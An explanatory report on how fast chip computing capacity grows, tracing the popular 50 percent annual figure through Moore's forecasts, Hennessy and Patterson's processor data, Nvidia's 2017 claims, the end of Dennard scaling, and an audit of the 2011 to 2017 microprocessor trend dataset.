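# Annual growth in chip computing capacity and the evidence for a rate of about 50 percent

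## What does chip capacity mean, and how is its yearly growth calculated?

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Its capacity is the amount of computing it can hold or do. Since the first microprocessors of the early 1970s, that capacity has grown roughly exponentially, meaning by a fairly steady percentage each year. That percentage is often given as 50, but whether this is right depends a good deal on what people measure, since transistor counts, speed, value for money and worldwide supply have all grown at different rates.

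### The hardware terms

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch that chips turn on and off to store data and do arithmetic. Calculations of growth usually start from the Intel 4004 of November 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor. It had 2,300 transistors, ran 60,000 instructions per second and used half a watt of power, according to *CPU DB*, a paper by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues about a Stanford database of 790 processors.

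A die is one piece of silicon. A package is the product a customer buys, and it may contain several dies wired together. Manufacturers can't print a die above a certain size, so Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has joined dies inside one package since its Blackwell generation of 2024. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) treats such a package as a single chip. This is reasonable, but it means that replacing one die with two doubles the chip's transistor count even if the transistors themselves haven't improved.

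The clock rate is the number of basic steps a processor takes each second. The 4004 took up to 740,000 (740 kilohertz), while modern processors take billions (gigahertz). A core is a part of the processor that can carry out instructions on its own. Early processors had one core, and current ones have many. A thread is a single sequence of instructions, and some cores can work on more than one thread at a time. A computer's general-purpose processor is its central processing unit, or CPU. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has a great many simpler cores that apply the same instruction to different pieces of data at once. Engineers designed GPUs for drawing images, but they are also very well suited to AI, which mostly consists of multiplying large grids of numbers.

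A benchmark is a fixed set of programs that testers run on different machines to compare their speeds. The standard benchmarks for CPUs are the SPEC family, and its integer tests (SPECint) are the usual measure of single-thread performance, which is how fast a processor runs one sequence of instructions. SPEC's programs have changed several times since 1989, so old and new scores aren't directly comparable. Danowitz and colleagues found machines that had scores on two versions, averaged the ratios between the scores, and used that average to convert the older results. A forty-year series of speeds therefore depends on several of these conversions, and an error in one affects the figures for every earlier processor.

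The common measure of an AI chip's capacity is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. The figure normally comes from a specification sheet rather than a test. It is a theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each one does per clock step and by the clock rate. For example, Nvidia's first tensor cores, introduced in 2017 to multiply grids of numbers, each did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per step. At 1.5 billion steps a second, one tensor core has a peak of 192 billion FLOP/s, and a chip has hundreds of them. Real programs often fall short of the peak, for instance because the arithmetic units have to wait for data from memory.

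FLOP/s figures also depend on the number format, which is how many bits (zeros and ones) the chip uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32, and so on down to FP4. More bits give more precision but take more storage and computing, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, span a fifteenfold range: 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 on its ordinary cores, about 130 trillion in FP16 on the same kind of core, and 990 trillion in FP16 on its tensor cores. Comparing an old chip's FP32 figure with a new chip's tensor-core figure therefore mixes changes in format and circuit design with other improvements.

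Finally, thermal design power (TDP) is the amount of heat, in watts, that a chip's cooling has to handle. Researchers use it as a stand-in for power consumption because manufacturers publish it. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook estimate that TDP is often about two-thirds of a chip's peak power draw.

### Four things that can grow

Chip capacity can mean how much one chip holds, how much computing one chip does, how much computing is available per dollar or per watt, or how much computing all the world's chips can do together. Each of these measures grows at its own rate.

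A chip's capacity is the number of transistors it holds. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* shows an increase from 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021. The count therefore doubled every 2.03 years on average, which is growth of about 41 percent a year. The computational scientist Karl Rupp collected the data. He notes in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* that Intel no longer releases transistor counts for its processors, which leaves a gap in the record.

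Transistor counts alone don't show how fast chips have become. Pollack's rule, an old rule of thumb among chip designers, says that a processor's performance rises with the square root of its complexity, so quadrupling the transistors only doubles the speed. Danowitz and colleagues tested this by adjusting their processors to a common manufacturing technology, which separates the benefit of more transistors from that of faster ones. They found that performance rose somewhat more slowly than the square root. By their fit, doubling the transistor count raised it by about 29 percent. Actual processors improved more than that because their transistors also got faster, which contributed nearly as much to performance as better design did.

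GPUs can use extra transistors more easily because their work splits into many identical pieces. Epoch AI estimates that FP16 speed across AI chips grows 36 percent a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues get 62 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues include only Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, and they treat tensor cores as a continuation of the earlier FP16 series, whereas Epoch AI tracks them separately. The two estimates therefore differ by 26 percentage points even though they measure the same quantity in the same number format.

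Computing capacity can also be measured per dollar or per watt of power. Price-performance is computing capacity divided by purchase price. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation. That is very close to 50 percent, but it covers only three years and measures growth per dollar, not per chip. A chip can get faster without offering better value if its price rises by the same proportion.

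The growth factor for speed per watt is the growth factor for speed divided by the growth factor for power, where a growth factor is 1 plus the yearly rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that, for the best Nvidia chip of each year, FP16 speed grew 68.7 percent a year and power (TDP) grew 8.6 percent. Dividing 1.687 by 1.086 gives 1.553, so speed per watt should have grown by about 55 percent a year, which is close to their direct estimate of 55.4 percent. Subtracting the two percentages would have given 60 percent, which is too high.

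The world's total capacity grows much faster than any single chip's, because manufacturers sell more chips as well as better ones. Total capacity can mean the flow, which is the capacity sold in a given period, or the stock, which is all the capacity in existence at a given date. Epoch AI finds that the flow of AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, an annual growth rate of 150 percent. If the average chip sold became 50 percent more powerful each year, the number of chips sold would have to rise by two-thirds a year to account for that growth. Neither the growth of the flow nor the improvement in chips can be calculated from the other without knowing how fast the number of chips sold is growing.

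### The growth rate and the doubling time

Growth of this kind compounds, with each year's gain building on the last. To find the annual growth rate between two dates, divide the later value by the earlier one, take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of years between them, and subtract 1:

annual growth rate = (later value ÷ earlier value)^(1/*n*) − 1

Banks use this formula for compound interest, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses a variant of it for GDP growth. For example, the Computer History Museum's page *2015* covers fifty years of Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts double about every two years. It starts with the 4004's 2,300 transistors in 1971 and ends with 8 billion in an Nvidia Titan in 2015. The ratio is about 3.48 million, and its 44th root is 1.41, so the growth rate is 41 percent a year.

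Averaging the yearly gains overstates growth when the gains are uneven. Suppose a company releases a new chip every second year, each with twice the capacity of the last. The yearly gains are 0, 100, 0 and 100 percent, which average 50 percent, but capacity that doubles every two years grows by only 41 percent a year. Real chips also improve unevenly. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

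The doubling time is how long capacity takes to double at a constant rate:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 50 percent a year, the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.405, or 1.71 years. A doubling time of *T* years corresponds to a yearly growth rate of 2^(1/*T*) − 1. Doubling every two years is therefore 41 percent a year, every 18 months is 59 percent, and every year is 100 percent. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well at low rates, such as those on savings accounts, but at 50 percent it gives 1.4 years, which is almost four months too short.

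The calculated growth rate also depends on the method. The World Bank lists three main methods for calculating average growth: least squares, exponential endpoint and geometric endpoint. The formula above is the geometric one. The exponential method treats growth as compounding continuously, so the rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the end value to the start value, divided by the number of years. For the museum's two chips, the exponential method gives 34 percent and the geometric method gives 41 percent, though the growth is the same. Least squares fits a trend through all the data, so a single odd chip at the start or end matters less. When researchers fit a straight line to the natural logarithms of chip data, the slope is also a continuous rate, and they have to convert it to a yearly percentage. For example, a slope of 0.405 means growth of 50 percent a year.

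Small differences in the rate add up quickly. The table gives the growth in capacity over five and ten years.

| Annual growth rate | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 36% | 2.3 years | 4.7 times | 22 times |
| 41% | 2.0 years | 5.6 times | 31 times |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 7.6 times | 58 times |

From the same starting point, growth of 50 percent a year produces almost twice as much capacity after ten years as growth of 41 percent. After twenty years, capacity is about 3,300 times its starting level at 50 percent and about 965 times at 41 percent.

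### Why the charts use a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart, equal distances stand for equal amounts, which works badly for transistor counts. If the top of the chart is the 58.2 billion transistors of 2021, and growth was steady, every chip from before 2011 sits in the bottom 4 percent and the first thirty years look like a flat line at zero. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas, 2024) illustrates the difference with hard-drive capacity, which is also hard to read on an ordinary chart.

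The other advantage is that constant growth becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means a higher rate. If growth slows, the line bends. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, drew his 1965 graph this way, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains.

Readers may not notice the bend. Robinson and colleagues showed people sets of small charts, one of which had a different amount of curvature from the rest, and asked them to pick out the one that looked different. Each scale had a slight advantage for some of the curves.

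Logarithmic charts also make large errors look small. Capacity doubled between 24 and 25 times in the transistor data from 1971 to 2021, so on a chart 20 centimetres tall, each doubling takes up about 8 millimetres. A chip with half the transistors that the trend predicts is 8 millimetres below the line, and to most readers it will appear to be on the line. Similarly, two forecasts that start at the same point and rise at 41 and 50 percent a year are only about 7 millimetres apart after ten years, although the faster one represents nearly twice as much computing.

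A twofold error in the final count changes the calculated growth rate more when the period is shorter. Over the fifty years from 1971 to 2021, mistakenly doubling the final count would raise the rate from 41 to 43 percent. Over seven years, the same mistake would raise a 50 percent rate to 66 percent.

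## Where does the 50 percent figure come from, and why did processors fall below it?

The 50 percent figure comes mainly from the processors of the late 1980s and the 1990s, which ran a single sequence of instructions about 52 percent faster each year. Gordon Moore's forecasts were about the number of components on a chip and imply growth of 100 and 41 percent a year, though people often connect the 50 percent figure with Moore's law. In 2017 Nvidia and its chief executive used 50 percent for processor speed, transistor counts and the speed of the company's GPUs. By then processor speed had been growing more slowly for over a decade, mainly because chips had reached the limit of the power they could use.

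### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to have a defect, and the manufacturer has to throw defective chips away. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 components in 1965, and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years. Ten doublings turn 64 components into about 65,000.

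The 1965 forecast was for the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least. A factory could put more components on a chip, but each one would cost more. The forecast did not cover speed.

Ten years later, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) found that the component count had kept doubling about once a year, and broke the growth down by source. The count had doubled 16 times since the first planar transistor of 1959, which is about 65,000-fold growth. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explain about 640-fold growth. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other.

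The most complex chip of 1975, a 16,384-bit memory chip, already packed its components almost as tightly as possible. Moore thought that better packing could at most quadruple the number of components on a chip, so he expected growth to slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore's breakdown gives a rate of about 50 percent if the contribution from cleverness is excluded. The remaining 640-fold growth over 16 years is 49.8 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore didn't calculate this rate, and he suggested a doubling every two years, which is 41 percent a year. Transistor counts followed his forecast closely, also growing 41 percent a year from 1971 to 2015, according to the Computer History Museum.

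### Hennessy and Patterson's 52 percent

The best-known source for a rate near 50 percent is a computer design textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, who won the 2017 Turing Award. Its first chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), opens with a chart covering about forty years of processors. The chart compares their speed on SPEC's integer tests with that of the VAX-11/780, a computer from 1977. The chapter also gives growth rates for clock speed.

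| Period | Growth in speed per year | Growth in clock rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1986 | 22% | under 15% |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | almost 40% |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | under 2% |
| 2011 to 2015 | under 12% | under 2% |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | under 2% |

According to Hennessy's lecture slides, *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (2019), the chart tracks the highest score of each year. It therefore measures the speed of the best available processor rather than a typical one.

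From 1986 to 2003, processor speed grew 52 percent a year, making processors about 1,200 times as fast. Growth then slowed, and by 2018 processors were only about nine times as fast as in 2003. If growth had continued at 52 percent a year, they would have been more than 500 times as fast.

The textbook's growth figures are approximate. Hennessy and Patterson put annual growth before the mid-1980s at 25 percent in an earlier edition and 22 percent in the newer one. They also estimate in the newer edition that processors in 2003 were about 25 times as fast as they would have been if the pre-mid-1980s rate had continued. The factor would be about 42 at 22 percent growth and about 28 at 25 percent, so the figure of 25 is probably left over from the earlier edition. The textbook also gives a doubling time of two years for 52 percent growth, but the correct time is 1.66 years.

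Hennessy and Patterson have also given other rates for the same era. Their 2019 article, *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, puts growth at "approximately 50%" a year between 1986 and about 2002, but the abstract of the 2018 lecture on which it is based gives 60 percent for the "Golden Age" that began in the 1980s. *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, an article in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report*, calls 60 percent a rule of thumb among chip designers of the time. Over 17 years, processors become about 1,000 times as fast at 50 percent annual growth and almost 3,000 times as fast at 60 percent.

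The 3.5 percent at the other end covers only two or three years, so it's weak evidence of any long-run rate. Thompson (2020), in slides for a Boston University conference, gives a similar rate of 4 percent for 2015 to 2018. The earlier rates on those slides, 52, 23 and 12 percent, match the textbook's, but the 52 percent period starts in 1994 instead of 1986.

### What Nvidia said in 2017

Nvidia used this history to argue that GPUs would take over from CPUs. In *A New Computing Era*, a talk in Singapore, Nvidia fellow Kirk (2017) showed the widely copied chart of microprocessor trends. Mark Horowitz and colleagues had collected the data up to 2010, and Karl Rupp had extended it to 2015. The slide labels single-threaded performance "1.5X per year" for the earlier decades and "1.1X per year" for the recent ones. The next slide adds a line for GPU computing, also labeled "1.5X per year".

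These two lines measure different things. The CPU line shows single-thread performance, whereas a GPU's performance is the combined output of all its cores. The slide's example is Nvidia's Volta chip, with 120 trillion FLOP/s, a peak it reaches only on its tensor cores. The slide credits the CPU data to Horowitz and Rupp but gives no benchmark, number format or source for the GPU line.

At a conference in Beijing in September 2017, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the number of CPU transistors had grown 50 percent a year while CPU performance had grown only 10 percent, according to CDRinfo's *NVIDIA CEO Declares Death of Moore's Law, Outlines Company's GPU-centered Ecosystem* (2017). PC Perspective's *Yet another obituary announcement for Moore's Law* (2017) uses the same wording and credits the trade newspaper DigiTimes, so both articles probably come from the same report.

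Huang seems to have made the same claim before, which makes it less likely that a reporter mixed up the two quantities. In *Nvidia CEO Says Moore's Law Is Dead* (2017), the journalist Alan Patterson covered a talk that Huang gave in Taipei a few months earlier and mentioned an expected 50 percent increase in transistor density.

A rate of 50 percent a year is too high for transistors. The long-run figure is 41 percent, and Intel's chips had fallen behind even that. Hennessy and Patterson found that Moore's law began to slow around 2000, and that by 2018 chips fell short of Moore's prediction by a factor of roughly 15. If the whole gap opened after 2000, growth in those 18 years averaged about 22 percent a year. Huang's 10 percent for performance is closer to the historical record. It fits the textbook's "under 12 percent" for 2011 to 2015, but is well above the 3.5 percent for the years after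 that.

Intel disagreed with Huang and had said at its own event in Beijing a week earlier that Moore's law still held. Part of the dispute was over what Moore's law means. In *AI Is Eating Software*, Huang defined it as the combined effect of better CPU design and Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use less power. By that definition, Moore's law is about performance, whose growth had clearly slowed. Moore himself had counted the components on a chip, and that number was still increasing.

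### Dennard scaling and the power limit

Thompson's slides show how abruptly processor clock speeds leveled off. They rose from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002, a 120-fold increase. At the same pace, a chip in 2018 would have run at about 270 gigahertz. The 2018 chip on the slide has six cores running at 4 gigahertz.

The reason is power. Each time a circuit switches, it has to move electric charge, and this uses energy. The power that switching takes is proportional to

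capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

Capacitance is the amount of charge a circuit holds per volt, and smaller circuits have less of it. Power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the power to a quarter.

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard explained that if designers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, each square millimetre of silicon uses the same power as before, even though it holds more transistors and they switch faster. Moore had made a similar point in 1965, when he wrote that smaller structures could run faster on the same power per unit area.

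Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, a teaching page, gives the arithmetic for one generation of chips, which took two or three years:

1. The width of each transistor shrinks by a factor of about 1.4, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor of 1.4. The energy for each switch depends on capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.8.
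3. The clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Twice the transistors at 1.4 times the speed would need 2.8 times the power, but each switch takes 2.8 times less energy, so total power doesn't change.
4. Designers use the extra transistors to get about 1.4 times as much work out of each clock step. Together with the faster clock, this doubles performance.

Doubling every two to three years is growth of 26 to 41 percent a year, less than the 52 percent that processors achieved. Designers got the rest partly by raising the clock rate faster than the transistors alone allowed. They did this with pipelining, which divides each instruction into short stages so that the processor can work on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. Shorter stages allow a faster clock. Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two stages, while a later version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz and colleagues estimate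 that without such changes, processors would have been running at only about 500 megahertz when they wrote.

The faster clock used more power than Dennard's rule allowed for. According to Danowitz and colleagues, between the 80386 and the Pentium 4 the smallest features on a chip shrank 16-fold and the clock rate rose 200-fold, but the voltage fell only about fourfold. Power per unit of area should therefore have risen 200-fold (16 × 200 ÷ 4²). If the voltage had fallen 16-fold and the clock rate had risen only 16-fold, power per unit of area would not have changed (16 × 16 ÷ 16² = 1). The actual increase was about 32-fold, because designers saved power, for example by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

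Supply voltage had never fallen as fast as Dennard's rule required. Manufacturers kept it at 5 volts for years because other components used 5 volts, and when they began to lower it, it fell roughly in proportion to the square root of feature size. From the early 2000s it fell even more slowly. Transistors leak more current when designers lower the voltage at which they switch, which limits how far the supply voltage can fall.

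Once voltage stops falling, smaller transistors save energy only through their lower capacitance. Each switch then takes about 30 percent less energy, but the chip has twice as many transistors. If it uses them all, it needs about 1.4 times as much power as the chip before it, even at the same clock rate. By the early 2000s, ordinary cooling could not remove much more heat. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power as the main reason clock rates stalled.

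Sources date the end of Dennard scaling differently. The textbook dates the effect on processor speed to 2003, while Hennessy and Patterson's article says Dennard scaling slowed significantly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because fast processors reached their cooling limits first, while energy per transistor kept improving for some years, but more slowly.

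### Instruction-level parallelism

Designers also sped up single programs through instruction-level parallelism. Many neighbouring instructions don't depend on each other's results, so a processor can carry them out at the same time. Unlike using several cores, this needs no effort from the programmer. Early processors took 4 to 10 clock steps per instruction, according to Hennessy's slides, while later ones could complete four or more instructions per step.

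The difficulty is that about a quarter of instructions are branches, where the next instruction depends on a result the processor may not have yet. The processor guesses which way the program will go and continues without waiting for the result. If the guess is wrong, it has to discard the work it did after the guess and start again from the branch.

Hennessy and Patterson describe a processor with 15 pipeline stages that starts four instructions at every clock step. It can have 60 instructions in progress, including about 15 branches whose outcomes it has to guess. For all 15 guesses to be right 90 percent of the time, each has to be right 99.3 percent of the time, and few programs are that predictable. If each guess were right 95 percent of the time, all 15 would be right less than half the time.

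In tests with 12 SPEC integer programs, this approach caused an Intel Core i7 to throw away an average of 19 percent of the instructions it carried out, and 39 percent for one program. The discarded instructions also use power, so extending the approach became harder to justify just as power became scarce.

### Many cores and Amdahl's law

In May 2004 Intel cancelled its latest single-core project and turned to processors with several cores. Two cores at a moderate clock rate can do more work for the same power than one core at a very high clock rate. But a program only benefits from the second core if its work is divided between the two, and programmers now had to divide it themselves.

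Amdahl's law, which is more than fifty years old, describes the limit. If a fraction *s* of a program's running time has to happen in sequence, then with *N* cores

speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

If a program takes 100 seconds on one core and 1 second of that work can't be divided, 64 cores shorten the other 99 seconds to about 1.55. The program then takes about 2.55 seconds and runs about 39 times as fast. Hennessy and Patterson give about 35 for this case, somewhat below the formula's result. By either figure, a program that is 99 percent divisible loses more than a third of the benefit of 64 cores. Even unlimited cores couldn't make it run more than 100 times as fast, because the 1 second would remain.

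Power also limits how many cores can run at full speed. Hennessy's example is a 24-core Intel server chip with a thermal design power of 165 watts. One core alone can run at 3.4 gigahertz, but running all 24 at that speed would take 255 watts, so the chip slows to 2.2 gigahertz when every core is busy. For a future 64-core chip, Hennessy estimated that a limit of 180 watts would let only 46 cores run at full speed. Engineers call the part of a chip that has to stay off "dark silicon".

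Extra cores raise a chip's total output, or throughput. Even with all the cores included, Hennessy puts the growth of throughput at about 40 percent a year for more than 40 years, which comes to roughly a millionfold. The biggest factor was clock speed, which rose about 1,300-fold, from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz. Going from one core to 32 contributed another factor of 32.

### Two checks on the processor record

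The textbook's series follows the fastest processors, but its later scores partly measure the number of cores. Some compilers, the programs that translate code into a processor's instructions, can automatically spread a test meant to run on one core over several. The textbook acknowledges that the fastest SPEC integer results since 2007 have all used this feature.

The programmer Jeff Preshing tried to remove this effect in a February 2012 analysis, *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*. He collected 5,052 SPEC results for 715 CPU models over 17 years. He dropped the six test programs that gained most from automatic parallelisation and averaged the scores on the rest, because excluding every result that used it would have left no data for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7 families. He then converted the results from three versions of SPEC to a common scale and drew a trend line for mainstream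 processors by eye.

On that line, speed rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or 52 percent a year. In the eight years from January 2004, it rose only 4.6-fold, or 21 percent a year. These rates are close to the textbook's 52 and 23 percent, although Preshing followed ordinary processors and the textbook followed the fastest. Floating-point speed grew 64 percent a year before 2004 and 21 percent a year afterward. Leaving the six programs in raised the newest scores by up to 25 percent, but it also raised the converted older scores, so the trend hardly changed.

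Of two processors near the line, a Pentium 4 from February 2004 ran at 3.2 gigahertz and scored 8.1, and a Pentium G850 from June 2011 ran at 2.9 gigahertz and scored 31.7. The newer chip was almost four times as fast with a slower clock, so all of the gain came from doing more in each clock cycle.

The agreement between the two series is good evidence for a rate of 52 percent from 1996 to 2004, but the series aren't fully independent, because both use SPEC scores and depend on conversions between versions of the benchmark. Preshing's data also can't be used to test the textbook's rate for 1986 to 1995, and a line drawn by eye doesn't provide a margin of error.

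Danowitz and colleagues used their Stanford database, CPU DB, which covers 17 manufacturers, to separate the gains due to manufacturing from those due to design. They measured progress in manufacturing by the time a basic circuit called an inverter takes to switch when it drives four others like it. If this delay halves between two generations, they assume that an old design built with the new transistors could run at twice the clock rate. Main memory hasn't sped up as much, so they also assume that the chip gets four times as much cache, its fast built-in memory, for every doubling of the clock rate. They attribute the remaining improvement to better design and software.

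By this method, design and software made processors about 100 times as fast in the 25 years or so after the 80386, and manufacturing contributed nearly as much. The article gives no yearly rates, but a hundredfold gain over 25 years is about 20 percent a year, and two gains of that size combine to about 45 percent a year. This rough estimate is lower than 52 percent partly because the period includes several years after the slowdown.

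Some of the gain credited to design came from compilers. On one Intel processor design, scores on a SPEC program called libquantum rose 18-fold with no change to the hardware. SPEC's overall integer score is a geometric mean of the scores on 12 programs, so an 18-fold gain on one raises it by about 27 percent.

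## What do the 2010 to 2017 measurements show?

In the data behind the most widely copied chart of microprocessor trends, transistor counts grew about 56 percent a year between early 2011 and mid-2017. Over the same period, single-thread performance grew about 9.5 percent a year and clock rates fell. But the 56 percent figure comes from comparing a single-die Intel chip with a four-die AMD package. Counting only one of the AMD dies lowers the rate to 25 percent.

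### How the data set came together

Horowitz, Labonte, Shacham, Olukotun, Hammond and Batten collected the original data, which run up to 2010, and plotted them as *35 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*. C. Moore (not Gordon Moore) later drew trend lines through the points and extended them into the future. In 2015 Rupp added newer chips to the plot to see whether those extensions had turned out right.

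For the older chips, he read the values off the published plot with a program called g3data. The user marks a few known values on the axes and then clicks each point, and the program converts its position into a number. This is less precise than copying from a table, but the errors should be small. On a chart 700 pixels tall that covers seven powers of ten, a click that is one pixel off changes the value by about 2.3 percent, which hardly matters for a growth rate over several decades.

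He entered the newer chips' values by hand from public sources. Comments in the data file cite Wikipedia's list of Intel Xeon processors, hardware news sites and, for the speed scores, SPEC's database of results. The first added chip dates from February 2011, although people usually describe the added data as covering 2010 to 2017.

The chart has five series. *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020), a later release, lists them as transistors, single-thread performance (the SPECint score), clock frequency, thermal design power and the number of logical cores. A logical core is a thread that the chip can run, so a physical core that handles two threads counts as two logical cores.

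The data set is small. Geerolf (2024), in *Microprocessor Trend Data*, counted 100 transistor values, 102 clock rates, 102 power figures, 91 core counts and 76 SPECint scores in a version that covers 1971 to 2021, or about two chips a year. The Stanford database that Danowitz and colleagues used has 790 processors for its first forty years.

SPEC changed its tests in 2017, so the file multiplies the scores of chips released after that year by 9.0 to keep a single series. This factor comes from one processor, Intel's Xeon Platinum 8180, which scored 83.6 on the 2006 tests and 9.31 on the 2017 tests, a ratio of 8.98.

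Other tests of the same processor give a different factor. WikiChip's *Integer*, a page of 2017 scores, lists several results from 9.43 to 9.79 for servers with two of these chips. Using 9.79 would make the factor about 8.5 and lower every converted score by 5 percent.

Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, tested whether one fixed factor is good enough for converting scores between versions of the tests. They took machines with scores on both versions and predicted the new score from the old one in two ways, first with the average ratio that Danowitz and colleagues had used, then with a regression that also used details such as the clock rate and the number of cores. From the 2006 tests to the 2017 tests, the fixed factor explained about 83 percent of the variation in scores and the regression 80 percent.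 The regression did better for the two earlier changes of version, but they judged the gain too small to be worth the trouble. A fixed factor is therefore a reasonable choice here, though an average over many machines would be safer than a ratio from one. The growth rates for 2011 to 2017 don't depend on this factor, because both SPECint scores used to calculate them come from the 2006 tests.

### Gaps and errors in the newer rows

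The file lists 20 chips from February 2011 to July 2017. Intel made 13 of them, AMD four and IBM three, and none dates from 2015. Only 12 have a value in all five series. Six have no SPECint score: the three IBM processors, two models of Intel's many-core Xeon Phi, and AMD's Epyc 7601. The three chips without a transistor count are all Intel chips from 2016 and 2017.

Two of those three belong to the server family that Intel launched in July 2017, code-named Skylake-SP. In *SemiAccurate has Skylake-SP die shots, sizes, and more*, Demerjian wrote that Intel had released die sizes, die photographs and transistor counts for more than 30 years but now kept them secret, while AMD had just published all of them for Epyc. Intel said that two of its divisions considered the information proprietary, according to DV Hardware's *Intel refuses to share Skylape-SP die shots and transistor counts*. Demerjian's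 website, which is critical of Intel, speculated that the die was larger, and so more expensive to make, than Intel wanted people to know. Whatever Intel's reason, the record since 2017 is weighted towards companies that willingly publish their transistor counts.

Of the file's three chips from 2017, the two Intel chips have speed scores but no transistor counts, and the AMD chip has a transistor count but no speed score. So nobody can calculate all five growth rates up to 2017 from the same pair of chips.

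Some of the values in the file are guesses. The power figure for IBM's Power7+ comes from an internet forum thread and is reused for the Power8.

One row seems to have the wrong name. It lists an IBM "Power8" from August 2016 with 8.0 billion transistors and 96 threads. According to IT Jungle (2016), the original Power8 had 4.2 billion transistors, while its successor, the Power9, has 8 billion and comes in a version with 24 cores that run four threads each. IBM's slides, presented by Thompto (2016) that August, also give 8.0 billion for the Power9. The row therefore almost certainly describes the Power9 and uses the date of IBM's presentation. The file has another row for the Power9 in April 2018, so the same design appears twice, 20 months apart.

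The file is also inconsistent about packages with several dies. It lists 2.4 billion transistors for AMD's Opteron 6284SE from May 2012 and 1.2 billion for the Opteron 6380 from November 2012, although both run 16 threads. The higher figure probably covers both dies in the package, and the lower figure only one.

### Five growth rates

All the calculations below start from Intel's Xeon X5690, a six-core server processor from February 2011. They end with the Epyc 7601 of June 2017 for transistors and threads, and with the Xeon Platinum 8180 of July 2017 for the other three series.

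| Measure | Xeon X5690 | Final value | Final chip | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.17 billion | 19.2 billion | Epyc 7601 | 16.4 times | 56% |
| Threads | 12 | 64 | Epyc 7601 | 5.3 times | 30% |
| Single-thread performance (SPECint 2006) | 46.7 | 83.6 | Xeon Platinum 8180 | 1.8 times | 9.5% |
| Power (TDP) | 130 watts | 205 watts | Xeon Platinum 8180 | 1.6 times | 7.4% |
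| Clock rate | 3.47 GHz | 2.5 GHz | Xeon Platinum 8180 | 0.72 times | −5.0% |

Transistor count grew by a factor of 16.4 (19.2 ÷ 1.17) in the 6.33 years (6 years and 4 months) between the two chips. Raising 16.4 to the power 1/6.33 gives 1.555, which is growth of about 56 percent a year and a doubling time of 1.57 years. Single-thread performance, growing at 9.5 percent a year, would take 7.6 years to double.

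In the file, February 2011 appears as 2011.02 and June 2017 as 2017.06. It is easy to subtract these as ordinary decimals by mistake, which gives 6.04 years instead of 6.33 and overstates the annual growth rate for transistors at 59 percent.

None of the five rates is very close to 50 percent. Transistor growth is above it, and the other four are far below. Two of the rates also depend on questionable measurements, since the Epyc's transistor count covers four dies and the SPECint scores don't come from a single thread.

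The fall in the clock rate partly reflects the file's use of the base rate, which is the speed the manufacturer advertises for sustained work. Modern processors can run faster when power and temperature allow, a feature Intel calls turbo. SPEC's published test reports list top speeds of 3.73 gigahertz for the X5690 and 3.80 for the Platinum 8180, so the top speed rose slightly while the base rate fell by more than a quarter. The base rate had to fall because many more cores shared a power budget that had grown much less. The power limit is about 11 watts per thread for the X5690 and less than 4 for the 8180.

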